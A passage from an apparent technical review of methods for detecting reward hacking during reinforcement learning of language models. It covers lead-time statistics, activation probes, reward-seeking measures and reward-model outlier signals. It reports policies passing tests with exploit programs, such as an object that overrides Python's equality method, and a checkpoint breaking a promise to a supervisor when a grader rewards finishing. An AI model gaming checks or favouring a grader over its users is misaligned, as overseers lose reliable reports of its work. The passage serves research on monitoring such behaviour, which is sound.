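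Finding an onset in a finished log is also different from warning of it during training. RHDA dated the HealthBench self-praise onset to step 454, six steps before the reference, but it could also read what the policy wrote after step 460. The start of a shortcut is much easier to find once the shortcut dominates the outputs. To measure how early RHDA can warn, researchers would have to give it only the log up to the current step, and ask again as training continues. They would also need to include runs without hacking. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm.

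### Why two rising curves will show a lead

In the constant-growth example, the hack rate reaches 5% at step 81 and 50% at step 142. If the signal is a 5% hack rate and the event is 50%, the lead is 61 steps. Lowering the signal's threshold to 1% increases the lead to 95 steps. But the signal and the event are both defined by the hack rate, so these leads only show that it takes time to rise.

Anything that rises during training, such as output length, KL divergence or a probe's score, will cross a low enough threshold before the event, whether or not it is related to hacking. A researcher who chooses the thresholds after seeing both curves can therefore always report a positive lead in a single run.

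Several runs with different onsets provide a better test. In this invented example, the step at which signal A crosses its threshold changes with the onset, while signal B crosses its threshold at step 60 in every run.

| Run | Onset of hacking | Signal A crosses | Lead of A | Signal B crosses | Lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 155 | 45 | 60 | 140 |
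| 3 | 300 | 250 | 50 | 60 | 240 |

Signal B has the longer average lead, at 140 steps against 45, but it would go off at step 60 even in a run that never hacked, so it is no more informative than the step count. Signal A is useful because hacking follows it after a fairly constant delay. Comparing only the average leads would favour Signal B, so a report should give the lead for each run.

### What a fair report needs

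Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends fixing the statistic, the sampling plan and the uncertainty calculation before looking at new results, so that analysts can't adjust them until the result looks right. She also advises using separate data to choose a threshold and to report its performance. For lead times, this means setting thresholds on some runs and measuring leads on others. Repeating the calculation over a range of thresholds, as Wang and colleagues do, shows how much the measured lead time depends on the threshold.

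A signal that always goes off catches every run that hacks, but it also goes off on every healthy run. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures false alarms in a simulated computing cluster, where 60% of the reinforcement learning jobs peak in quality and then decline while the rest keep improving. Its rule stops a job after the job's independent evaluation score has fallen twice in a row. The rule caught 99% of the declining jobs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every reinforcement learning job 65% of the way through caught all the declining jobs, but with a false alarm rate of 64.5%.

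Even that rate looks too low, because a rule that stops every reinforcement learning job has a false alarm rate of 100% on the healthy ones. The figures fit if the calculation also counts other kinds of fine-tuning job as healthy, since the rule never stops those. In that case, the false alarm rate of Zhang and colleagues' own rule would be slightly over 2% on healthy reinforcement learning jobs alone. Real runs may be harder, since these quality curves are synthetic. With the noisiest evaluations they tried, their rule caught only 70% of declining jobs and its reported false alarm rate rose to 14%.

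The healthy runs should also resemble the ones that hack. In a study of early indicators, EleutherAI tried to predict which coding exploits a model would eventually use in more than 10% of its outputs. It fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning. By the second cut-off, the trend in its best indicator ranked all six exploits that passed 10% above all ten cases that did not. But most of those ten came from control models that had never trained on exploits, and EleutherAI thinks this made the task too easy. It also chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others.

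Having few healthy runs also leaves the false alarm rate uncertain. If a signal raises no alarms in ten healthy runs, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Some runs end without reaching onset. If a signal crosses its threshold at step 300 and training stops at step 500 without any hacking, the signal could be a false alarm or could have a lead time of more than 200 steps. Leaving the run out hides a possible false alarm. Recording the last step as the onset, as Deng and colleagues do, gives a lead time of exactly 200 steps even though no onset was observed. The report should list such runs separately and give the step at which each ended.

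Longer training can sometimes show whether a run had little hacking only because it stopped too soon. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports less hacking after training on easier coding problems. Extending all of those runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hack rates, so the reduction was not just due to stopping too soon.

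Lead time should be measured separately in each of several runs with different seeds. Deng and colleagues found that runs of one recipe can start hacking at very different steps, so a lead from one run may not hold for the next. Averaging the curves before measuring the lead can also distort it. Suppose the signal and the hack rate each jump from 0% to 100%, with the signal always 10 steps ahead, and hacking starts at step 100 in one run and step 200 in another. The averaged signal passes a threshold of 35% at step 90, but the averaged hack rate doesn't pass 60% until step 200. The averaged curves give a lead of 110 steps, although the lead is 10 in both runs. Beigi and colleagues read their 40-step lead from averaged curves, so it may differ from the leads in individual runs.

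The useful lead starts at the step when a developer could have known about the crossing. CHERRL's smoothing uses two later steps, so a live monitor with the same rule would be two steps behind. Waiting for confirmation can add a much longer delay. Zhang and colleagues normally evaluated each job after every 15% of its training. Requiring three successive falls instead of two cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and requiring four cut it to 2. The declining jobs peaked at 55% of training or later, which left time for only about three more regular evaluations. With two falls required, evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with less than 1% when evaluating every 30%.

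The current hack rate, when it can be measured, is an obvious baseline for a new warning signal, because a low rate that has started to rise is already a warning. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints with similar current hack rates to see whether their signal adds information. Output length is even easier to measure. In *Better Call Reward*, the trained model's answers were 86 words longer on average than the original model's, and its accuracy on 320 held-out examples was 43 percentage points lower. If a word count gives 50 steps of warning in such a run, a probe that gives 40 adds little unless it raises fewer false alarms. The new signal and each baseline should be compared at the same false alarm rate, since a lower threshold would make either one warn earlier.

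## Signals inside the policy that come before visible hacking

A policy may learn to recognise an exploit before using it often. If so, developers could get a warning by questioning the policy or by reading its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. Beigi and colleagues tested this idea in the coding experiments described earlier. The earliest signs appeared about 140 steps before sustained hacking. A combined signal appeared about 40 steps before it, after gold reward had peaked.

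During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, the pass rate on the incomplete tests (the proxy) climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests (gold) peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The hack rate rose mainly over the last 60 steps, towards a ceiling of about 65%.

### Three abilities and three ways to measure them

Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME for a combination of three abilities: judging whether a program does the intended task, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and reasoning about how it could exploit the proxy. For example, given the program that "sorts" a list by returning an object that equals everything, a policy with all three abilities can state that the program doesn't sort the list, predict that it will pass the incomplete tests, and explain that it passes because the object overrides Python's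 equality method.

Beigi and colleagues measured each ability in three ways:

1. **Chain of thought.** They looked for evidence of the ability in the reasoning the policy wrote while solving problems.
2. **Direct questions.** At each checkpoint they showed the policy the same tasks and programs and asked one question per ability. For exploits, they asked whether some concrete mechanism could let the program pass a limited evaluator while failing the task. The policy didn't see any test results or rewards.
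3. **Activation directions.** They used the answers to the direct questions at step 200 to find, for each ability, a direction in activation space that separates high-scoring from low-scoring examples. Projecting a new example's activations onto the direction gives a single number, available before the policy writes its answer.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the written evidence from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as showing the ability. The models agreed on 94% of these yes-or-no labels, and their averaged label matched human annotators' labels on 92% of 600 audited examples.

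The combined score uses a fixed set of programs that are all hacks. It is the share of these programs for which the policy's answers to the direct questions show all three abilities: judging correctness, predicting the proxy and explaining the exploit. The score can't exceed the rate for the weakest ability. If the three rates are 60%, 50% and 30%, the combined score is at most 30%.

The chain of thought revealed the least. Direct questions elicited the full combination more often throughout training, and about a third of the exploit recognition they uncovered was missing from the policy's written reasoning. The activation directions ranked a high-scoring example above a low-scoring one 85% to 90% of the time on held-out data. When the directions were built without some kinds of exploit, the figure was still 81% to 86%.

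### The order in which the signals appeared

For the direct questions, Beigi and colleagues dated each ability to the step where its rate reached 25%. The activation signals appeared in the same order, but slightly earlier.

| Ability | Activations (step) | Direct questions (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the proxy | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 |

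Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25%, began near step 164. The combined score crossed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, near step 124. The warning time was longer for exploit reasoning, at about 60 steps, and for correctness judgements, at more than 130.

The policy's reasoning about programs that exploit the proxy also changed. At step 40, it justified 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and identified only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it justified 14% and identified 74% as wrong, often adding that the proxy would accept the program anyway.

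The lead of 40 steps depends on the threshold of 0.35, which Beigi and colleagues call descriptive. They report that the signals keep the same order at nearby thresholds, but the lead changes. Sustained hacking came about 20 steps after the combined score reached 0.55 and more than 60 steps after it reached 0.15. In that range, lowering the threshold by 0.1 adds roughly 10 steps of warning. The lead could also differ in a new run, given the variation in onset that Deng and colleagues found.

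### Forecasting beyond the current hack rate

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the combined score adds any information to the current hack rate. They took 200 checkpoints from before the onset, grouped them by both measures, and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Later rate, low score | Later rate, middle score | Later rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
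| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

In every row, checkpoints with a higher combined score hack much more 20 steps later. Those that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score later hacked 37% of the time, compared with 25% for those that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score. Ranking these two groups by their current hack rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

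This is the best evidence that the score is more than a delayed or relabelled hack rate. However, the training step could also explain the result, because the table doesn't hold it constant. If two checkpoints both have a hack rate of 4%, one at step 60 and the other at step 140, the later one probably has a higher combined score, but it is also closer to the usual onset, so the step number alone would predict more hacking. The recent trend in the hack rate might also help predict hacking, since a rate that has just risen from 1% to 4% is more worrying than one that has stayed at 4%. Because neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other, 200 checkpoints also provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

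Beigi and colleagues also asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to code, to see how often it gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice. Across checkpoints, the combined score explained 77% of the variation in the rate of misaligned answers, and the score rose about 45 steps before the rate did. Counting from step 124, the rate rose near step 169, about five steps after sustained hacking began, so a developer who was already measuring the hack rate would have had a warning by then.

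### Most of the lead disappears at the gold peak

The leads look quite different when measured to the peak in gold reward. The last column below shows these leads, calculated by subtraction from Beigi and colleagues' figures using the peak near step 100.

| Signal | Lead over sustained hacking (steps) | Lead over the gold peak (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness, activations | 142 | 78 |
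| Judging correctness, questions | 137 | 73 |
| Predicting the proxy, activations | 121 | 57 |
| Predicting the proxy, questions | 117 | 53 |
| Reasoning about exploits, activations | 68 | 4 |
| Reasoning about exploits, questions | 61 | −3 |
| Combined score | 40 | −24 |

Only correctness judgements and proxy predictions came well before gold reward began to fall. Exploit reasoning appeared around the peak in gold reward. The difference between 4 steps early and 3 steps late means little, because the dates are approximate. The combined score clearly came after the peak.

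Lowering the threshold of the combined score would not help much. If both curves use the same programs, the combined score could not have reached 0.25 before exploit reasoning did, near step 103. For the combined score to cross its threshold before the peak, the threshold would have to be close to 0.15, which Beigi and colleagues give as the baseline for honest behaviour. A threshold that low would probably set off alarms in healthy runs.

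In this experiment, over-optimisation began about 60 steps before sustained hacking. Gold reward fell that early partly because the policy went through an intermediate stage. Programs that pass the complete tests were the most common at first, then declined. Before outright hacks took over, partial solutions called "narrow-honest" became more common, which lowered gold reward but did not count as hacking.

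PRIME therefore gives early warning of hacking but not of over-optimisation. Its 40-step lead is useful to a developer who mainly fears that the policy will learn to cheat. The combined score comes too late for a developer who wants to stop training while the programs are at their best, and the signals that do come early enough are those most weakly connected to exploits.

### Whether the early abilities are signs of hacking

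Any coding training might make a policy better at judging whether programs are correct. If so, its correctness judgements would cross their threshold even in runs without a loophole.

Ordinary language models already carry information about whether code is correct. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared models' activations on correct and incorrect programs for the same tasks. In tests on four models, the resulting correctness signal picked out good programs better than the models' own probabilities or stated confidence did. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a simple probe can predict, before a model writes any code, whether its first attempt will pass. Therefore only a change in this information during training, not its presence in a policy's activations, could be a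 sign that hacking is coming.

Training a model to solve problems doesn't always make it better at judging solutions, though. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, then tested how well they judged solutions written by another model. Judging accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 4.6 for the 3-billion one and rose by 4.4 for the 7-billion one. The results may differ for judging code.

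PRIME's correctness score measures whether the policy gives a clear, specific assessment, not whether the assessment is right. A policy that confidently explained why a hack was a good solution could get full marks. This probably happened often early in training. Correctness judgements crossed 25% near step 27, but at step 40 the policy's reasoning still acknowledged only 11% of the hacks as wrong. The early rise may partly reflect the policy learning to give firmer answers about code, which could happen in any run.

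Exploit reasoning is a more specific signal, but asking about it directly makes it easier for the policy to show. The policy is given a program that already contains the exploit and asked whether the program could pass while failing the task, so it only has to explain the exploit. This measures whether the policy understands an exploit when asked, not whether it would look for one unprompted.

The diagnostic programs also use exploits that the researchers already knew. The activation directions did generalise to kinds of exploit left out of their training, but all three kinds involve Python and its testing tools, and a new policy might find an exploit unlike any of these. The same problem affects any monitor that developers prepare before training.

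### Reading early checkpoints with a late direction

Nobody could have used the activation signals as a live warning at step 22, because Beigi and colleagues built the directions from step 200, after hacking had become common. To get a live warning in a new run, a developer would need to take directions from an earlier run or another model and show that they still work in the new one.

Applying a direction from step 200 to earlier checkpoints also assumes that the direction means the same thing throughout training. If the policy had an ability from the start but training gradually rotated the direction representing it, early activations would project weakly onto the step-200 direction, and the projections would grow as training approached step 200. The ability would then seem to be emerging when only its representation had changed.

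Two studies of GRPO found different amounts of rotation in such directions. Wu and Tang used pairs of everyday sentences to build directions for shortcut-taking, deception and awareness of evaluation, both in the original models and in models trained with and without the loophole described earlier. Matching directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, an angle of at most about 8°. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a much larger rotation in Qwen3-0.6B. The direction that separates reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 between the original and trained models, an angle of about 63°. A new probe could still separate the two kinds of question perfectly, so the information had survived training.

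The studies used different models and concepts, so we can't infer from either how much PRIME's directions moved. Nabi also compared the original model with a publicly released checkpoint, so some of the rotation could come from differences other than GRPO. The safest remedy would be to fit a new direction at each checkpoint and report its accuracy and its angle to the old one.

PRIME's direct questions are a partial check because they don't depend on a frozen direction. They gave the same order of events, and each ability crossed its threshold on these questions only 4 to 7 steps after its activation signal did. Rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. But rotation or a small difference between the thresholds could explain why the activation signals crossed slightly earlier.

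### What the controls and the ablation answer

Beigi and colleagues tested what keeps the combined score high by copying the policy at about step 180, when the score was 0.74 and the hack rate 40%, and training each copy further with a different reward. With the original proxy, the score ended at 0.78. With random rewards, it fell back towards 0.15 over 70 steps. With a hardened proxy that blocked all three known exploits, it ended at 0.73.

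The random-reward result shows that continued training alone does not keep the score high. It also counts against the idea that the leading questions produce a high score regardless of what the policy has learned. But random rewards push a policy in no consistent direction and may have weakened many of its abilities, including some unrelated to exploits.

With the hardened proxy, the score stayed at twice the 0.35 threshold even though the known exploits no longer increased the reward. It also barely changed after a switch to gold reward. The score is therefore limited as an alarm, because a high value shows that the policy can still explain how to cheat but not that the current reward will make it do so.

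All of these copies started after hacking was well under way, so they can't show whether the abilities would have appeared in a policy trained on a hardened proxy from the first step. A developer needs to know this to estimate false alarms. The honest baseline of 0.15 covers only the combined score. Because that score requires all three abilities, it can stay low while correctness judgements and proxy predictions rise, and those are the only signals that came well before the gold peak.

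Wu and Tang's experiment has a control closer to what is needed, because it includes runs where the policy couldn't rewrite the tests. Throughout training, they scored the policy's own outputs by projecting them onto their shortcut direction. The average score stayed flat in the control runs and rose along with the hack rate in runs where the policy could rewrite the tests. They don't report the score rising before the hack rate. This makes sense if hacks score higher than other outputs, because the average then rises as hacks become more common. PRIME avoids this effect by giving every checkpoint the same programs.

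Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the activation directions affect behaviour. Removing the part of the policy's activations that lies along all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, directions built from shuffled labels, or a direction associated with coding success. Adding the PRIME directions increased hacking.

Removing the directions had little effect on ordinary coding ability. Accuracy on problems with no evaluator fell from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%. This is good evidence that the directions don't merely represent programming skill. However, removing them also made narrow-honest programs less common and ordinary failures more common. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions are involved in writing code to suit an evaluator, which is a broader behaviour than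 cheating.

The ablation is evidence that the directions help cause hacking once they are well developed. It doesn't show whether their weak early form, near steps 22 to 43, helps cause hacking more than 100 steps later. A more direct test would be to remove the directions early in a run, continue training, and see whether hacking starts later.

### Other models and other thresholds

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the final combined score and hack rate both rose with model size, from 0.10 and 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.62 and 48% at 7 billion, and 0.78 and 65% at 14 billion. OLMo and Llama 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave results similar to the 7-billion Qwen model, so the pattern isn't limited to one model family.

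These results link the score to hacking across models but provide little evidence about false alarms. The smallest model was the only one that hardly hacked, and it may have scored low because it couldn't answer the questions well. A better test would be to check whether the score stays low for a capable model that solves problems honestly.

A threshold chosen for one model may also be misleading for another. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest score in the comparison, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 48%, the same as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.62. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training partly suppressed the hacking without removing the understanding. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher than their base models in all three families, so developers would probably need to calibrate the alarm for each model.

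### From knowing what the grader wants to acting on it

The Llama result suggests a different measurement: how far a policy's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed one, described by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It works as follows:

1. Write documents stating that the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader might like one style of Python loop and the user another.
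2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while the balance between other pairs of authorities changed much less. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

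Models that had learned to hack also depended more on the grader's supposed preferences. On a test of Python style, the average shift towards those preferences was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues propose that a sudden increase in this dependence during training could serve as an early warning of hacking, but say that this still needs validation. Because the comparison used models that had already learned to hack, it shows that the two tendencies occur together but doesn't show which comes first. Measuring the warning time would require testing many checkpoints, and the main o3 experiment needed 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint.

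An earlier paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, including code and health advice. An internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" became active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, a proportion at which evaluations of the models' answers did not yet show misalignment. This shows that an internal change can be measurable while ordinary outputs still look normal, but it doesn't give a lead in training steps because the comparison is between proportions of incorrect data.

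### Hacks that begin without exploit reasoning

PRIME's timeline suggests that a policy understands an exploit before using it often. EleutherAI found a different pattern when it fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of coding exploits. The model's reasoning contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5% of the 56 exploits observed at an early checkpoint, but in only 17% of 192 at a later one. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as more deliberate.

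The two findings are compatible if occasional accidental hacks come first, the policy then learns why they work, and frequent hacking follows. In that case, exploit reasoning could still give warning of a 25% hack rate, but not of the first few hacks. Fine-tuning on examples may also produce a different sequence from reinforcement learning, where the policy has to find exploits that earn reward.

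EleutherAI's early indicator tries to estimate the chance of an exploit while it is still too rare to observe. It trains a second copy of the model, the donor, to produce exploits, then uses the opening words of the donor's reasoning to start the original model's response. The estimate corrects for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way:

estimated exploit rate = average of [exploit × (probability of the opening under the original model / its probability under the donor)]

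Here "exploit" is 1 if the completed response exploits the test and 0 otherwise. If half of the responses with a certain opening exploit the test, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the donor to produce that opening, the estimate is 0.005%.

The early absolute estimates were poor. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was about three in a billion, while sampling showed about three in 10,000. EleutherAI explains that the method looked for deliberate reasoning and so missed accidental exploits, which made up most of the early ones. Only the trend in the estimates was useful, in the easy prediction test described earlier. On the same test, tracking the probability the model assigned to a set of ready-made exploits did no better than chance, so even signals inside the policy that seem closely related can differ in how well they predict hacking.

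## Signals from the reward model and from training statistics

To use PRIME's signals, a developer must know in advance what to look for, because theignals come from questioning the policy or fitting activation directions for particular abilities. Other signals come from data that training already produces or could produce with little extra work, such as the reward model's internal representation of each response, the size of the policy's activations, and the curves in the training log. Several of these signals change sharply at about the stage of training when hacking appears. Most of the experiments show only that the two happen at about the same time, which is weaker evidence than a signal that changes before hacking appears.

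### Outliers in a compressed reward model

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward model that limits how much information about a response can influence its score, in order to filter out features, such as length, that accompany good answers without making them good. The best-performing version represents each response as 128 normal distributions, each with its own mean and spread. The model draws a random value from each distribution, and a small network converts these values into a reward.

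The training loss is the usual preference loss plus β times the KL divergence between these distributions and a standard normal. A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 carries no information about the response and adds nothing to the loss. If a number instead has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, its KL divergence is 2.3 nats, so with β = 0.1 it adds 0.23 per response. That is large compared with the preference loss from guessing at random between two responses, which is 0.69, so training keeps information only if it makes preferences considerably easier to predict.

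This compression also seems to make hacked responses stand out. The InfoRM experiments used GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was badly repetitive, too cautious to answer a harmless question, or off topic. In plots of the compressed representation, most hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while other responses stayed close. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably indicate hacking. A developer would therefore need to train a compressed reward model for monitoring, but could use it to monitor a policy that is training on an ordinary reward model.

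To follow the outliers during training, Miao and colleagues defined the Cluster Separation Index (CSI):

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters by their position in the compressed representation, and find the centre of each cluster.
2. Measure the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from each centre to the nearest response from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add the results.

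If 100 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and another 20 form one at a distance of 6, the index is 50 + 120 = 170. If all 120 responses were in the nearer cluster, the index would be 60.

When a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on a dataset of requests for help, and then stayed high. Outliers appeared in the plots at the same time, and the same happened on other datasets. Some agreement is almost inevitable, because the index is calculated from the positions of the plotted responses. The agreement shows that the index detects outliers, but not that it rises before quality falls. These runs also had no gold reward model, although the paper used one in separate simulations. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring has some latency and requires running the policy on test prompts.

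They also proposed stopping training early if the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. This rule suits a sudden jump but would work badly for gradual growth. An index that rose by 5% at every evaluation would not trigger it until the 201st evaluation, when the index would be about 18,000 times its starting value.

### A statistical test for outliers

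Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting model's responses normally vary in each direction. If those responses have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, a new response at a Euclidean distance of 5 from the centre is unremarkable along the first axis, where its Mahalanobis distance is 0.5. Along the second axis, its Mahalanobis distance would be 5.

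The new measure is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP):

1. Compute the compressed representations of responses from the starting model and from the current policy.
2. Find the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the starting model's representations. For each policy response with representation s, calculate D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Use the chi-squared distribution to find the probability that a response from the starting model would be at least this far from the mean.
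4. Report the share of policy responses for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

With 128 dimensions, D² averages about 128 for the starting model, and the 1% cut-off is about 168. About 1% of the starting model's responses should exceed the cut-off, which gives MOP a natural baseline that CSI lacks. The real baseline may be higher, because the calculation assumes that the representations are normally distributed, and Miao and colleagues discard extreme responses from the starting model to make this more nearly true.

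In tests on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets, hacked responses consistently had larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. In a direct comparison on one model and dataset, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. Euclidean distances overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for almost every response.

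During training on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. For the same four models on three of the datasets, Miao and colleagues also tracked how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's. This win rate fell markedly late in training. They give no lead time between the rise in MOP and the fall in win rate, and report only that MOP rises together with the outliers.

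One test suggests that MOP at least rises early enough to be useful. With a Llama 2 policy, stopping at MOP's warning gave a much higher win rate than completing the run, and a higher one than using a KL penalty. The warning may still have come after the peak, since stopping somewhat late would also avoid most of the decline.

Distance from the starting model is also an imperfect sign of hacking. Training is supposed to change the policy, and a response could be an outlier because it is unusually good. The GPT-4 labels don't reliably separate these cases from hacking, because they cover only three visible faults and don't require a high proxy score. A rambling answer would count as hacked even if the reward model scored it poorly, and a confident, well-written falsehood might not be counted.

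The signal is harder to interpret if training also uses it. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward to discourage outliers, and report that MOP then stays low. Because training with this penalty directly optimises for low MOP, the result isn't independent evidence that hacking has stopped. The GPT-4 win rate is better evidence, and it remained more stable with the penalty.

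### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

Another signal comes from the policy itself and needs no special reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the "energy" of a set of activations as the sum of their absolute values. A layer's energy loss is its input energy minus its output energy, averaged over the words or word fragments in a response. A layer that receives the activations 3 and −4 and returns 2 and −1 has an energy loss of 7 − 3 = 4.

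During PPO training, energy loss in the final layer increased gradually, mostly because the energy coming out of the layer fell. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had a larger increase than normal responses from the same trained model. Other layers sometimes showed similar trends, but less consistently across models and datasets.

Hacked responses have higher energy loss than normal ones, but this comparison does not show which comes first, the high energy loss or the hacking, because both groups come from a policy that has already learned to hack. Energy loss also rises throughout training, so a developer would need runs without hacking to learn how much increase is normal.

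Miao and colleagues support the link with a theorem. It bounds the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt:

mutual information ≤ average of (energy loss + offset)² / (2σ²) + a constant

They argue that, up to a point, a higher energy loss lowers this bound and so pushes the policy towards responses that are less related to the prompt. However, they define the offset as the average energy coming out minus the average energy going in, which is the negative of the average energy loss. The average on the right is therefore the variance of the energy loss. If the energy loss of every response rose by the same amount, the bound would not change, so the theorem doesn't explain why a rising average should matter.

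The case rests on experiments in which responses with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts. Penalising changes in energy loss during training also largely removed the late decline in win rate. On a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 3 policy's answers in 51% of comparisons with a policy trained with a KL penalty, and preferred the KL-penalised policy's answers in 20%. This makes energy loss a promising target for intervention, but penalising it can work even if it gives no advance warning.

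### Hidden states and preferences

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide more general evidence that a policy's activations contain information about response quality. They measured the similarity of hidden states (the activations passed from one layer to the next) between pairs of responses. Hidden states were more similar when people had preferred both responses or rejected both than when they had preferred one and rejected the other, and this difference grew in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also tended to receive more similar scores from the reward model.

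R2M feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into the reward model and retrains a small part of the reward model after each policy update. By the end of training, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences had risen from 72.3% to 77.4% with a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with a Llama policy. With random noise in place of the hidden states, the Llama policy's win rate on a standard benchmark was 26.4%, compared with 38.2% for the full method. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information that the reward model can use.

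Huang and colleagues found a static correlation and did not test whether these similarities change before over-optimisation begins. The similarities also may not work well as a warning signal as they stand, because the hidden states are related to both human preferences and the reward model's scores, and a warning signal has to identify cases where those two disagree.

### Comparing training and held-out progress

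A signal based on the closed-form model of GRPO discussed earlier needs only reward curves. Ghosh and colleagues reason that in a healthy run, reward on training problems and on held-out problems should approach their final levels at the same rate. Suppose both rewards start at 0.2, and training reward levels off at 0.8 while held-out reward levels off at 0.6. When training reward is 0.5 and held-out reward is 0.3, the policy has made 50% of its eventual progress on the training problems but only 25% on the held-out ones.

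To see when the two separate, they measure how quickly each curve is closing the distance to its plateau. If R is the current reward and R∞ the plateau, −log(R∞ − R) rises in a straight line during a simple exponential approach, and its slope is the rate λ. The coupling ratio is:

ρ = held-out λ / |training λ|

A ratio near 1 means the two curves are progressing together. Ghosh and colleagues treat a fall towards zero as a sign of reward hacking.

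They calculated the ratio for three models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 4 responses per prompt, the ratio stayed below 1 throughout training for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With 16 responses per prompt, it was about 1 over the middle 80% of training for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Larger groups of responses generally brought the ratio closer to 1.

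These results don't give a lead time, because a ratio that is low from the beginning has no clear crossing and the experiment contains no separate hacking event to compare it with. The measurements are also sparse, with two seeds per setting and held-out evaluations only every 100 steps. Near the end of training, the ratio can spike because the training rate in the denominator approaches zero. Ghosh and colleagues identify these spikes as numerical artefacts.

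A more basic difficulty is that the held-out reward applies the same kind of answer check to new problems. If a policy learned to pass the check with wrong answers on every problem, both curves would rise together and the ratio would look normal. The ratio detects a failure to generalise, which is closer to overfitting than to a gap between proxy and gold reward. Replacing the held-out reward with a gold reward would fix this, but the signal would then lose the advantage of not needing gold measurements.

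Even with a gold reward, the ratio could miss a large gap, because it measures each curve relative to its own plateau. If training reward rose from 0.2 to 0.9 and gold reward from 0.2 to 0.3 at the same rate, the ratio would be 1. Using it during a run would also require estimating plateaus that the curves hadn't reached yet. The rolling window, which covers 45% of the run, would add delay.

### Training collapse is a different event

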